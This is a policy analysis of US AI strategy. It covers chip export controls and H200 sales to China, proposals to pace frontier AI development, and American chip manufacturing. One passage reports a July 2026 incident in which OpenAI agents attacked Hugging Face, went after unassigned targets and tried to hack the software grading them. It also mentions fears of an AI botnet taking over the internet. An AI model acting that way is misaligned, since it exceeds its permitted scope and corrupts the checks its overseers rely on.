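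But if chips matter as much as Anthropic thinks, Chinese models should be far behind, and they aren't. Anthropic's explanation is that the controls leak, because smugglers bring chips into China and Chinese developers use American chips in data centers abroad. Some developers also use distillation, training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. This explanation is plausible, but it makes Anthropic's position hard to test, because strong Chinese models could mean either that the controls leak or that chips matter less than Anthropic thinks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese open-source models, as Tsinghua University researcher Xiao Qian pointed out in a quote in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

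Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish data on licenses for chip sales to China. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which are both on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Nvidia answered that the licenses came with strict conditions, but American officials can't easily see what a chip is computing once it is in China.

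The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, set out a fuller program in a 2026 report. It wants tighter American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, fewer gaps in the controls on chips themselves, and action against distillation. Equipment matters because if China could make its own advanced chips, it would no longer need American ones. The institute also wants Congress to ensure that the country has enough electricity and can build data centers. It values an American lead because that would give the United States more "time and leverage" to manage the risks of automated AI research, a more modest aim than the unchallenged dominance Trump wants.

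The Strategy also favors licensing and tracking chips, but mainly to keep them from rogue actors, and it expects China to remain one of several powers with advanced AI. Supporters of chip denial want to keep China well behind for years. By the Strategy's reasoning, their success would be a problem, because a rival falling further behind has the most to fear from an American intelligence recursion. China could also still hack or bomb a data center without those chips, since either takes much less computing power than training a leading model. A supporter of denial could reply that selling chips wouldn't reassure Beijing about American projects and would speed up Chinese ones.

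### Why a race could go wrong even if deterrence works

MAIM is meant to stop a state from starting an intelligence recursion. Critics of the race worry about the period before that, when companies hurry because their competitors are hurrying, each new model does more of the work of building the next one, and people have less time to check the results. Even if two governments fully deterred each other from starting a recursion, their companies could still be losing control of their models.

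The best evidence is the incident of July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the software that was grading them. No government was making a bid for supremacy, so a rival had no one to deter. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is a guess about future models, but the July incident was not unique to OpenAI. IFP notes that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have since reported similar, less elaborate cases.

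Amodei's other reason is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarking shows a new, steeper trend, but independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. IFP adds that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. The case for preparing to slow down still holds, since preparation has to come before the acceleration, but the case for slowing down today is weaker if the acceleration hasn't begun.

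In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi objected to an American race to superintelligence partly because it would force China to race too, when in his view China hadn't been trying very hard.

### From a ban to an option to slow down

The strictest recent public demand is a statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released in October 2025. It opposes building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety described the statement as a call for a moratorium and counted more than 50,000 signatories.

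Company leaders have generally avoided signing anything so restrictive. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares two letters from 2023. The heads of all the major AI companies signed one about the risk of extinction, which asked for no restrictions. Elon Musk was the only company leader who signed the other, which asked for a pause.

The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" falls between these positions. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

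*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, estimates from LinkedIn headcounts that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed the letter. The signatories include a striking number of the most senior employees. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Action Plan, who now works at OpenAI, also signed. He said that failing to plan for how to lower the rate of AI development would be "negligent", and he thinks an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

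The signatories turn to government because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). All the companies might be safer if they all slowed down, but each one gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves. That would be quicker than waiting for Washington, but Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

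"Pacing" has no agreed meaning. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. IFP would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips into safety research or into getting existing AI more widely used. Under IFP's version, AI could still improve much faster than it does today, which many signatories of the October statement would presumably find alarming.

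Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about uncontrollable AI, thinks the July letter is far too mild. In comments that thezvi reprints, Soares says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed at once. He also doubts that the security measures and oversight mentioned in the letter would do much against machines that improve themselves. thezvi, who endorses the letter, replies that its wording is deliberately ambiguous so that people who disagree about the danger can support the same first step.

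Soares and Amodei disagree about what extra time is good for. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous AI from models that weak. Today's models are capable enough to study, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If Soares is right that the usual safeguards are futile once AI is improving itself, slowing down mostly postpones the disaster, and the only good use of the extra time is to agree not to let AI reach that point.

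### How Amodei combines the two

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei (2026) summarizes the last step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

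The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives the fullest account of that step. Amodei thinks the two countries might agree on limits more easily if the United States first spent three to five years extending its lead. He would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A more ambitious deal could limit how fast AI improves itself. He considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

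The two halves of Amodei's plan depend on each other. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the second essay, he thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If America alone spent the extra year or two he wants on safety research, it could lose its whole lead. It therefore needs either a bigger lead or Chinese agreement, and Amodei wants to use chip controls to widen the lead and then bargain for the agreement.

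Amodei fears a catastrophic swarm within a year, but the wider lead would take at least three. He allows for this by saying the steps needn't come strictly in order. In the meantime, Freedom Bunker reports, he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successors, and Anthropic has delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks. The same article quotes an AI entrepreneur, Brivael Le Pogam, who complained that Amodei says nothing about how to restrain the regulators and that large companies would end up writing the rules.

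China may refuse to bargain on these terms. Its commerce ministry dismissed the September essay as a bid for technological hegemony, and Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. That describes the plan fairly, but the combination isn't absurd, since arms control has often involved rivals trying to outdo each other. Still, Beijing would have to believe that a deal offered it more than waiting for its own chip industry to catch up.

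Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would object to an agreement like this, as they do to a voluntary halt, unless there was a way to detect cheating and a credible threat to deter it. To detect cheating, IFP proposes hardware testbeds, prize competitions, a fully verifiable data center, and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor another country's computing power without its help. A country that relied on imported chips could be punished by cutting off its supply, but this threat doesn't work on China if Washington is already refusing to sell it chips.

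The Strategy's own threat may not be much more reliable. thezvi points out that North Korea and other states built nuclear weapons after correctly judging that nobody would escalate far enough to stop them. He also doubts that a few months of sabotage would achieve much. An AI agreement backed by a threat that nobody believes would be about as weak as one with no threat behind it.

### Seven disputed questions

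The four positions lead to different answers on most of what Washington has had to decide since the Action Plan came out:

1. Should American companies sell advanced chips to China, and if so, how good can the chips be?
2. How much should the government do to expand chip plants, power supplies and data centers at home? More capacity makes the country less dependent on Taiwan, but it could also make the race faster.
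3. Do exports of the AI stack to partner countries extend American influence, or do they give China and terrorists another way to reach American technology?
4. Which military decisions should AI make, and what safeguards should come with drones and cyber weapons?
5. Should the law impose duties on AI agents and their developers, and should states be free to write such laws if Congress doesn't?
6. How easy should it be for foreign AI scientists to work in the United States?
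7. Would a threat of sabotage restrain a dangerous project, or would it mainly add the risk of war?

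## Selling AI chips to China

Washington has changed its policy on selling AI chips to China several times since April 2025. It stopped sales of one Nvidia chip, allowed them again three months later, and then approved a much better chip. By May 2026 it had licensed nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but most don't seem to have reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing has held them up.

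### From the H20 to the H200

American controls on AI chips date from October 2022, when the Biden administration cut China off from high-end chips such as Nvidia's A100. To stay within the limits, Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market. One of them, the H20, is slow at arithmetic but has very fast memory, which suits it to inference, or running a model to generate output. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, estimated that the H20 outperforms the banned H100 by about 20% at inference. The institute wanted BIS to block the H20 because developers now rely on inference during training as well as after it, for instance when a model learns from its own answers.

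The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 by requiring a license, but reversed course in July. According to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the reversal followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had recently held meetings at the White House and in Beijing. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also won permission to resume sales of a similar chip.

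In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Later that month, Colette Kress, then the company's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had not published a regulation codifying the arrangement (Observer, *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates*, 2025). The deal therefore rested on an understanding between the President and a company, and its terms were not public. It soon mattered less because China's internet regulator, citing security, barred Chinese firms from buying H20s, and Nvidia reportedly stopped making them.

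On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. He said Xi Jinping, China's president, had "responded positively". According to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, the H200 is far more capable than the H20 and only one generation behind Blackwell, then Nvidia's best line. On the morning of Trump's announcement, federal prosecutors in Houston announced they had disrupted an operation to smuggle H200s to China.

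Neither Biden nor Trump in his first term had let China buy hardware this close to the best. Many in Congress objected, including some Republicans. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill requiring licenses to export certain AI chips. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the bill had a prominent opponent in the White House.

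### What the January rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into regulation, effective 15 January 2026. Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would deny licenses for such chips. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. That score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H200, which scores roughly 16,000, and AMD's MI325X both qualify, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't.

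The exporter has to certify or document that:

- American customers have enough of the chip already, so that no American order will wait because of a Chinese one.
- Making chips for China won't use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.
- The total processing performance sent to China and Macau, for that model of chip, is at most half of what American customers have received since its launch.
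- The buyer is not a military, intelligence or weapons user, and won't give such users remote access.
- The buyer screens its own customers and has described its physical security.
- The buyer has listed any remote users based in eight places, among them China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.
- A buyer that rents out computing power won't pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.
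- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment, on American soil.

The government appears to collect the 25% payment as a tariff. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, describe the payment as one of the rule's conditions, but the published text contains no payment requirement. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that Washington raised tariffs in parallel on chips with the same performance thresholds. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Shanghai would not need to pass through the United States if it didn't have to be tested there. Once it enters the United States, the tariff applies. This route may have a legal purpose, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

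The Council on Foreign Relations argued that the rule would probably block most or all sales if applied strictly, but would do little about the dangers that led to export controls if applied loosely. Many American customers are waiting for capacity on TSMC's most advanced production lines, so almost any H200 made for China uses capacity that could have gone to one of them. An honest exporter would therefore struggle to certify that it meets the rule's condition on factory capacity, except for chips already in stock.

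The record is somewhere in between. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell. But *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who runs BIS, pushed his staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over the objections of other agencies. If the report is accurate, the agencies most likely to know about a buyer's military ties lost some of these arguments.

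The rule also treats Chinese companies differently depending on where they want the chips. A company can apply for H200s for a data center in Shanghai, but BIS still presumes it will refuse them for the same company's data center in Malaysia. The opposite policy would make inspection easier, because American officials are much more likely to get into a building in Malaysia.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

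The licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 cover 21 applications. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) gives the exact total as 879,868 chips approved by 11 May, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Of these, 272,000 were for four companies that are now on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military ties:

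| Company | Chips approved | When the Pentagon listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, a former American official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips went to companies designated as Chinese military firms. His point is somewhat weakened by Eastland and Ford's finding that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were on the Pentagon's list of such firms only briefly, in February 2026, before the Pentagon withdrew it, and weren't on it when officials approved their licenses. Tencent, which accounted for 17% of the total, was on the list when its license was approved. That approval didn't necessarily break the January rule, which uses BIS's own definition of a military user and doesn't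 mention the Pentagon's list. But it meant that one department approved a very large order for a company that another had already linked to China's armed forces.

BIS approved all the chips that Tencent, Baidu and BYD requested, but only 8% of the about 950,000 that Alibaba requested. The reason for the difference isn't clear from the data.

An approval does not guarantee a sale. In late February, David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress that as far as he knew, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). By May, about ten Chinese companies had clearance, but none had received any chips. In July, Kessler told lawmakers that "very few" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post reported.

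Sales then picked up. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. The figure covers all Hopper chips, and Nvidia didn't say how much came from the H200, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

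Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, since $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia hadn't recorded most of these chips as sales by late October, or the reported number is too high.

On 17 November, Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecast assumed no such sales. She gave no reason. Beijing's import limits would be enough to explain the decision, but Huang's departure had also put Nvidia's China business under scrutiny. One market strategist quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought the company wanted to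 reassure regulators. Nvidia made the decision itself, and the rule that permits the sales is still in force.

Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". He was referring partly to a rule, announced that week, that limits how much computing power Chinese firms can rent from data centers abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented power supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing, so Bessent had some reason to treat it as the larger gap. But this doesn't show that the H200 limits are right. Beijing and Nvidia, rather than those limits, are holding sales down at the moment, and either could change its mind without a new US rule.

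### How large a model the chips could train

To estimate what the chips could do, suppose that Nvidia delivered every H200 that BIS approved and that China used them all together for 90 days to train one model. The total computation would be the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the number of seconds in that period.

The public totals don't separate H200s from AMD's chips, so this estimate assumes 580,000 H200s, about two-thirds of the total. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. Developers lose much of that while chips wait for data from one another, and 40% is a reasonable estimate of what a well-run project achieves. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.

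580,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The approved H200s could do about 3.6 times as much. At 30% efficiency the answer would be 2.7 times, and with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for part of the work, it could be much higher. The same calculation for other numbers of chips gives:

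| Chips used for 90 days | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, about what several firms have each received | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6% |
| 150,000, Tencent's approved total | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 93% |
| 580,000, the assumed number of approved H200s | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 times |
| 879,868, all approved chips, each counted as an H200 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 5.5 times |

Pooling all the chips is unrealistic without an order from Beijing. The buyers are competitors, the chips would need a very fast network to work on one model, and the processors alone would draw about 400 megawatts. Most buyers would also want to use many of their chips to serve customers.

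Tencent's row is more worrying because it doesn't depend on companies pooling their chips. If Tencent had received everything BIS approved for it, it could have trained a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about three months. A company with 10,000 H200s would need about four years. So the approvals were large enough to matter for the race, but the known deliveries to individual companies were too small, at least for training the largest models from scratch.

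### The sales against the Action Plan

In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith contrasts the H20 and H200 decisions with the Action Plan's aim of denying adversaries advanced computing power. He concludes that the plan's chip policies "haven't yet been realized".

A defender of the administration could say that the plan referred only to the very best chips. Washington still bans sales of Blackwell chips and the newer Rubin line to China. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales by saying the chip was only Nvidia's "fourth-best," and the administration reportedly planned to keep the chips sold to China about 18 months behind the best, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The timing gives this reading some support. The White House released the plan about a week after letting H20 sales resume, and its drafters presumably didn't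 think they were condemning a decision the President had just made.

The reading fits the H20 better than the H200. BIS's rule covers "advanced computing commodities", and the H200 is its leading example. BIS also says the rule's extra conditions protect national security, which would make little sense if the chips were harmless. The H200 sales depart from the plan's text, and the low deliveries don't change that, because the administration didn't cause most of the delay.

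The plan does contain the reasoning that led to the sales, though. Kratsios and colleagues argue for spreading American technology among allies and partners, but Huang applied the argument to China, telling investors that supporting Chinese developers would "help make the American tech stack the global standard". Kessler used similar language when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced the January rule, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The plan doesn't specify which aim should take priority when a customer is also an adversary, and in this case market share did.

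### The sales against the Strategy

The Strategy's nonproliferation pillar doesn't rule the sales out, since Alibaba isn't a rogue actor. The pillar would count against them if an H200 in China, or a model trained on it, could end up with a terrorist group or a country like North Korea. The January rule addresses this risk. Under it, BIS learns who has the chips and who will use them remotely, and cloud companies are restricted in what they can do with the resulting model weights, which is close to the licensing the Strategy proposes. But most of the information comes from the buyer, and BIS can't easily check it inside a Chinese data center.

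Other parts of the Strategy count against the sales. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the West's lead in chips as a decisive advantage, and they object to a hands-off policy partly because it would allow chip sales to adversaries. Keeping China from falling so far behind that it becomes desperate is a weak defense of the sales, because a few hundred thousand older chips wouldn't protect China from an American intelligence recursion, and its government would know that.

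Small, well-monitored sales could fit the Strategy more easily than the Action Plan, but anything close to the full 880,000 would conflict with it. None of its authors appears to have published a detailed view of the H200 decision. AI Frontiers, a publication backed by Hendrycks's center, has run articles on chip sales, but they don't necessarily reflect his views. A week after Trump's announcement, it published a guest article titled *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). A later article on the right way to sell chips was more open to sales, but criticized current controls for not protecting America's relative advantage in computing power.

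### Whether sales keep China dependent

Trump said he made the decision because H200 sales would cut demand for Chinese chips and so help American companies stay ahead of their Chinese rivals (Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025)). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that sales discourage Chinese companies from working harder to catch up. Huang was still making a version of the argument in December 2026, warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)).

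The idea is that every H200 sold in China takes a sale from Huawei, leaving it with less money to improve its chips and fewer engineers writing software for them. Chinese developers stay with CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform they already prefer, and leaving it becomes harder. Washington could later threaten to cut off the supply, but chips already sold would keep running for years.

The available evidence suggests that Huawei is short of chips, rather than short of customers as all of this assumes. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, cited one estimate that it would produce 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025, against more than 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy that year. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) notes that this estimate assumes the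 same production as the year before. Even if it's too low by half, BIS approved more than twice as many chips in about five months. Those chips are also better. According to AI Frontiers, the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's newer 910C.

Moolenaar's letter to Lutnick about the H200, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), claims that Huawei made the 910C with parts it had obtained illegally from abroad. It says Huawei's next chip, the 910D, was a step backward because Chinese factories couldn't match those parts at scale, which it attributes to controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that China's shortage of advanced chips was so severe that the government was rationing production at SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer.

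Moolenaar and Anthropic both want tighter controls, and Anthropic's low estimate of Huawei's capacity supports that position. The rationing is hard to explain if Huawei lacks buyers. If Chinese companies buy every chip Huawei can make, an H200 adds to China's supply rather than replacing a Huawei chip.

The dependence argument is stronger over the longer term. Chinese factories will presumably improve, and Huawei may have plenty of chips to sell in a few years. If Chinese developers have spent those years on Nvidia hardware, they would have little reason to switch. But the Chinese government could tell them to buy from Huawei, and their attachment to CUDA would then matter little. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies' access to the market as Chinese companies become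 more capable.

Beijing has done roughly this with both chips. It barred purchases of the H20, and by January 2026 Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 too, according to a headline carried in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). China now lets in small numbers, while most of the reported stockpile sits in Hong Kong. Its leaders seem to agree with Trump that unlimited American chips would hurt Huawei, which partly supports his theory. But for the same reason, they can block the policy by letting in just enough chips to meet urgent needs, which would give China the computing power without making it dependent on American chips.

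China may also be refusing chips to bargain for better ones. The Atlantic Council couldn't tell whether Xi had blocked the H20 to protect Chinese manufacturers or to hold out for something like the H200. If he was holding out, the tactic worked within months. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in December 2025 that China might ask for Blackwell chips next.

Another argument for selling doesn't rely on dependence. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that strict controls may be ineffective and would needlessly cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market, unless superintelligence is close. It claims that AI progress has plateaued. That looked doubtful when Trump approved the sales and looks more doubtful now, since the debate in 2026 has been over whether progress is speeding up or continuing at its earlier pace.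 The conditional argument still stands, because someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away has much less reason to object to a Chinese company training a very large model.

### Evidence that would settle it

Huawei's order book would be the most useful evidence. If the company has a long waiting list, American sales are adding to China's computing power and the dependence argument fails for now. If it has unsold chips, Trump is right that Nvidia is taking Huawei's customers. The Commerce Department may already have a good idea which is true. In December 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks asked it for its assessment of how good China's best domestic chips are and how many China can make. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reported that Moolenaar asked for the analysis behind the H200 decision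 the same month. Publishing the assessment or the analysis would help more than further testimony.

Nvidia's halt in November 2026 also offers a test of whether its sales to China were holding Huawei back. If they were, Huawei's output and software should now improve much faster than before. If SMIC instead keeps making about as many chips as it can and Chinese developers just have less computing power, the sales weren't what held Huawei back. The test is imperfect because Beijing was already protecting Huawei before Nvidia stopped, so the halt may not change much for either company.

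Releasing the stockpile in Hong Kong, if Beijing ever allowed it, would be a cleaner test of whether Nvidia's chips displace Huawei's. Alibaba and Tencent would suddenly have access to several hundred thousand H200s and would either cancel their Huawei orders or keep them and use both companies' chips.

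## Building chip plants and data centers

The H200s in storage in Hong Kong were made in Taiwan, and American data centers also depend on chips made there. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in the next decade at 10% or more. They expect an invasion to hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China has been funding its own chip industry. The West could lose its lead in chips to China, so they want governments to subsidize domestic chip plants.

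The Action Plan also supports building chip plants, but its main recommendation concerns the terms of government funding. Kratsios and colleagues ask the Commerce Department to get a strong return for taxpayers on CHIPS Act money and to remove "extraneous policy requirements". Under Biden, for instance, a company that wanted more than $150 million had to submit a plan for its workers' child care. Dropping conditions makes a grant worth more to the company, while asking for a return makes it worth less, so the recommendation leaves unclear whether chipmakers should end up with more help or less.

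### Intel, the tax credit and the deadline

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. The government had already awarded Intel all of this money, as $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion for a program to make secure chips for the military. The deal also removed the profit-sharing and repayment terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had received earlier.

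Hendrycks and colleagues expect subsidies to lower the cost of building in America, as a grant does. A share sale lowers it much less, because Intel's existing owners give up part of their company in exchange for the money. The sale did give the government a financial interest in Intel's survival. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst brought up Intel's "US policy support" when he asked about competition.

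The larger subsidy is a tax credit for chip plants, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in July 2025. On $100 billion of qualifying investment, the credit would be $35 billion, about four times the Intel deal. But it excludes projects that begin construction after 31 December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Several companies have broken ground in time, but others may miss out. Unless Congress extends the credit, Washington will withdraw its biggest subsidy for new plants while the country still can't make a complete AI chip.

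### Tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips in January 2026. The government uses this tariff to collect its share of H200 sales to China. Stan (2026) reports in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the tariff exempts chips for American data centers. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government hadn't published it by late August.

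The exemption is sensible for now, since a tariff on data center chips would mostly tax American AI companies for buying something they can't get at home. Such a tariff might even apply to chips whose main components came from Arizona, because those go to Taiwan for finishing and then come back. But with the largest buyers exempt, the tariff gives companies little reason to move AI chip production to the United States.

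The administration has been planning a wider chip tariff for some time. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes the commerce secretary's plan to exempt companies committed to American manufacturing. The tariffs that the administration proposed on 25 November 2026, under a different law, also spare much of the industry. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reports that chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment are exempt, although technology from China could face an extra 10%. Exempting the equipment directly helps American chip plants because the most important machines come from the Netherlands.

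So far the threat of a tariff has probably done more to attract investment than the tariff itself. Under a deal announced on 15 January 2026, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. Some of this probably overlaps with what TSMC had already promised. In return, a Taiwanese company building an American chip plant can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a large plant and building it slowly, unless officials hold it to a schedule.

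### What TSMC has built in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona plant, supported by a CHIPS grant from the Biden administration, began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, before Trump returned to office. It makes 4-nanometer chips. The nanometer figure is the name of a manufacturing process, not a measurement, and lower numbers mean newer processes.

The second plant will make 3-nanometer chips. TSMC has finished the building and plans to start high-volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). The earlier target was 2028, but American customers pressed the company to move faster. TSMC has started on a third plant and sent teams to Texas to look for more sites.

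In 2020, TSMC announced a plan to spend about $12 billion in Arizona, and by April 2024 it had raised that to $65 billion. It added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, said the latest sum would pay for about four or more factories, including chip-packaging plants, and that the schedule would depend on the market. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites an estimate that the site will eventually have ten chip plants and two packaging plants.

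TSMC thanked federal, state and city governments for their support, but this is weak evidence that the support caused its expansion, because a company facing a tariff has good reason to thank them. Demand for AI chips would have pushed TSMC to expand anyway. The company expects its foreign plants to take two to four percentage points off a gross margin of about 66%, which it can easily afford. The Strategy bases its case for subsidies on the assumption that companies need help with the extra cost of building in the United States. That looks less true of TSMC in 2026 than it did when Congress passed the CHIPS Act.

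TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it is building 13 advanced chip and packaging plants, compared with five or six in all other countries combined. It also introduces its newest processes there first. About a third of its revenue from wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) in the second quarter of 2026 came from 2- and 3-nanometer chips, which its Arizona plants can't make yet. American production can therefore grow for years without America's share of global production growing much.

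Elon Musk's planned chip operation, Terafab, could add capacity outside TSMC's control. It aims to make a test chip in mid-2027 and begin volume production in the second half of 2028, though Musk admits the dates are very uncertain. TSMC has discussed working with Terafab but says TSMC would have to run any shared factory, while Musk wants Terafab to run its own.

### Every Blackwell still goes through Taiwan

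Nvidia's Blackwell processor shows how much of the work remains abroad. Each one combines two very large dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant mounts these on a thin layer of silicon that carries signals between them. TSMC has made Blackwell dies in volume in Arizona since October 2025. It does all of this kind of packaging in Taiwan, so every die made in Arizona travels about 7,000 miles across the Pacific to become part of a working chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

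| Step | Where it happens now | When an American plant should do it |
|---|---|---|
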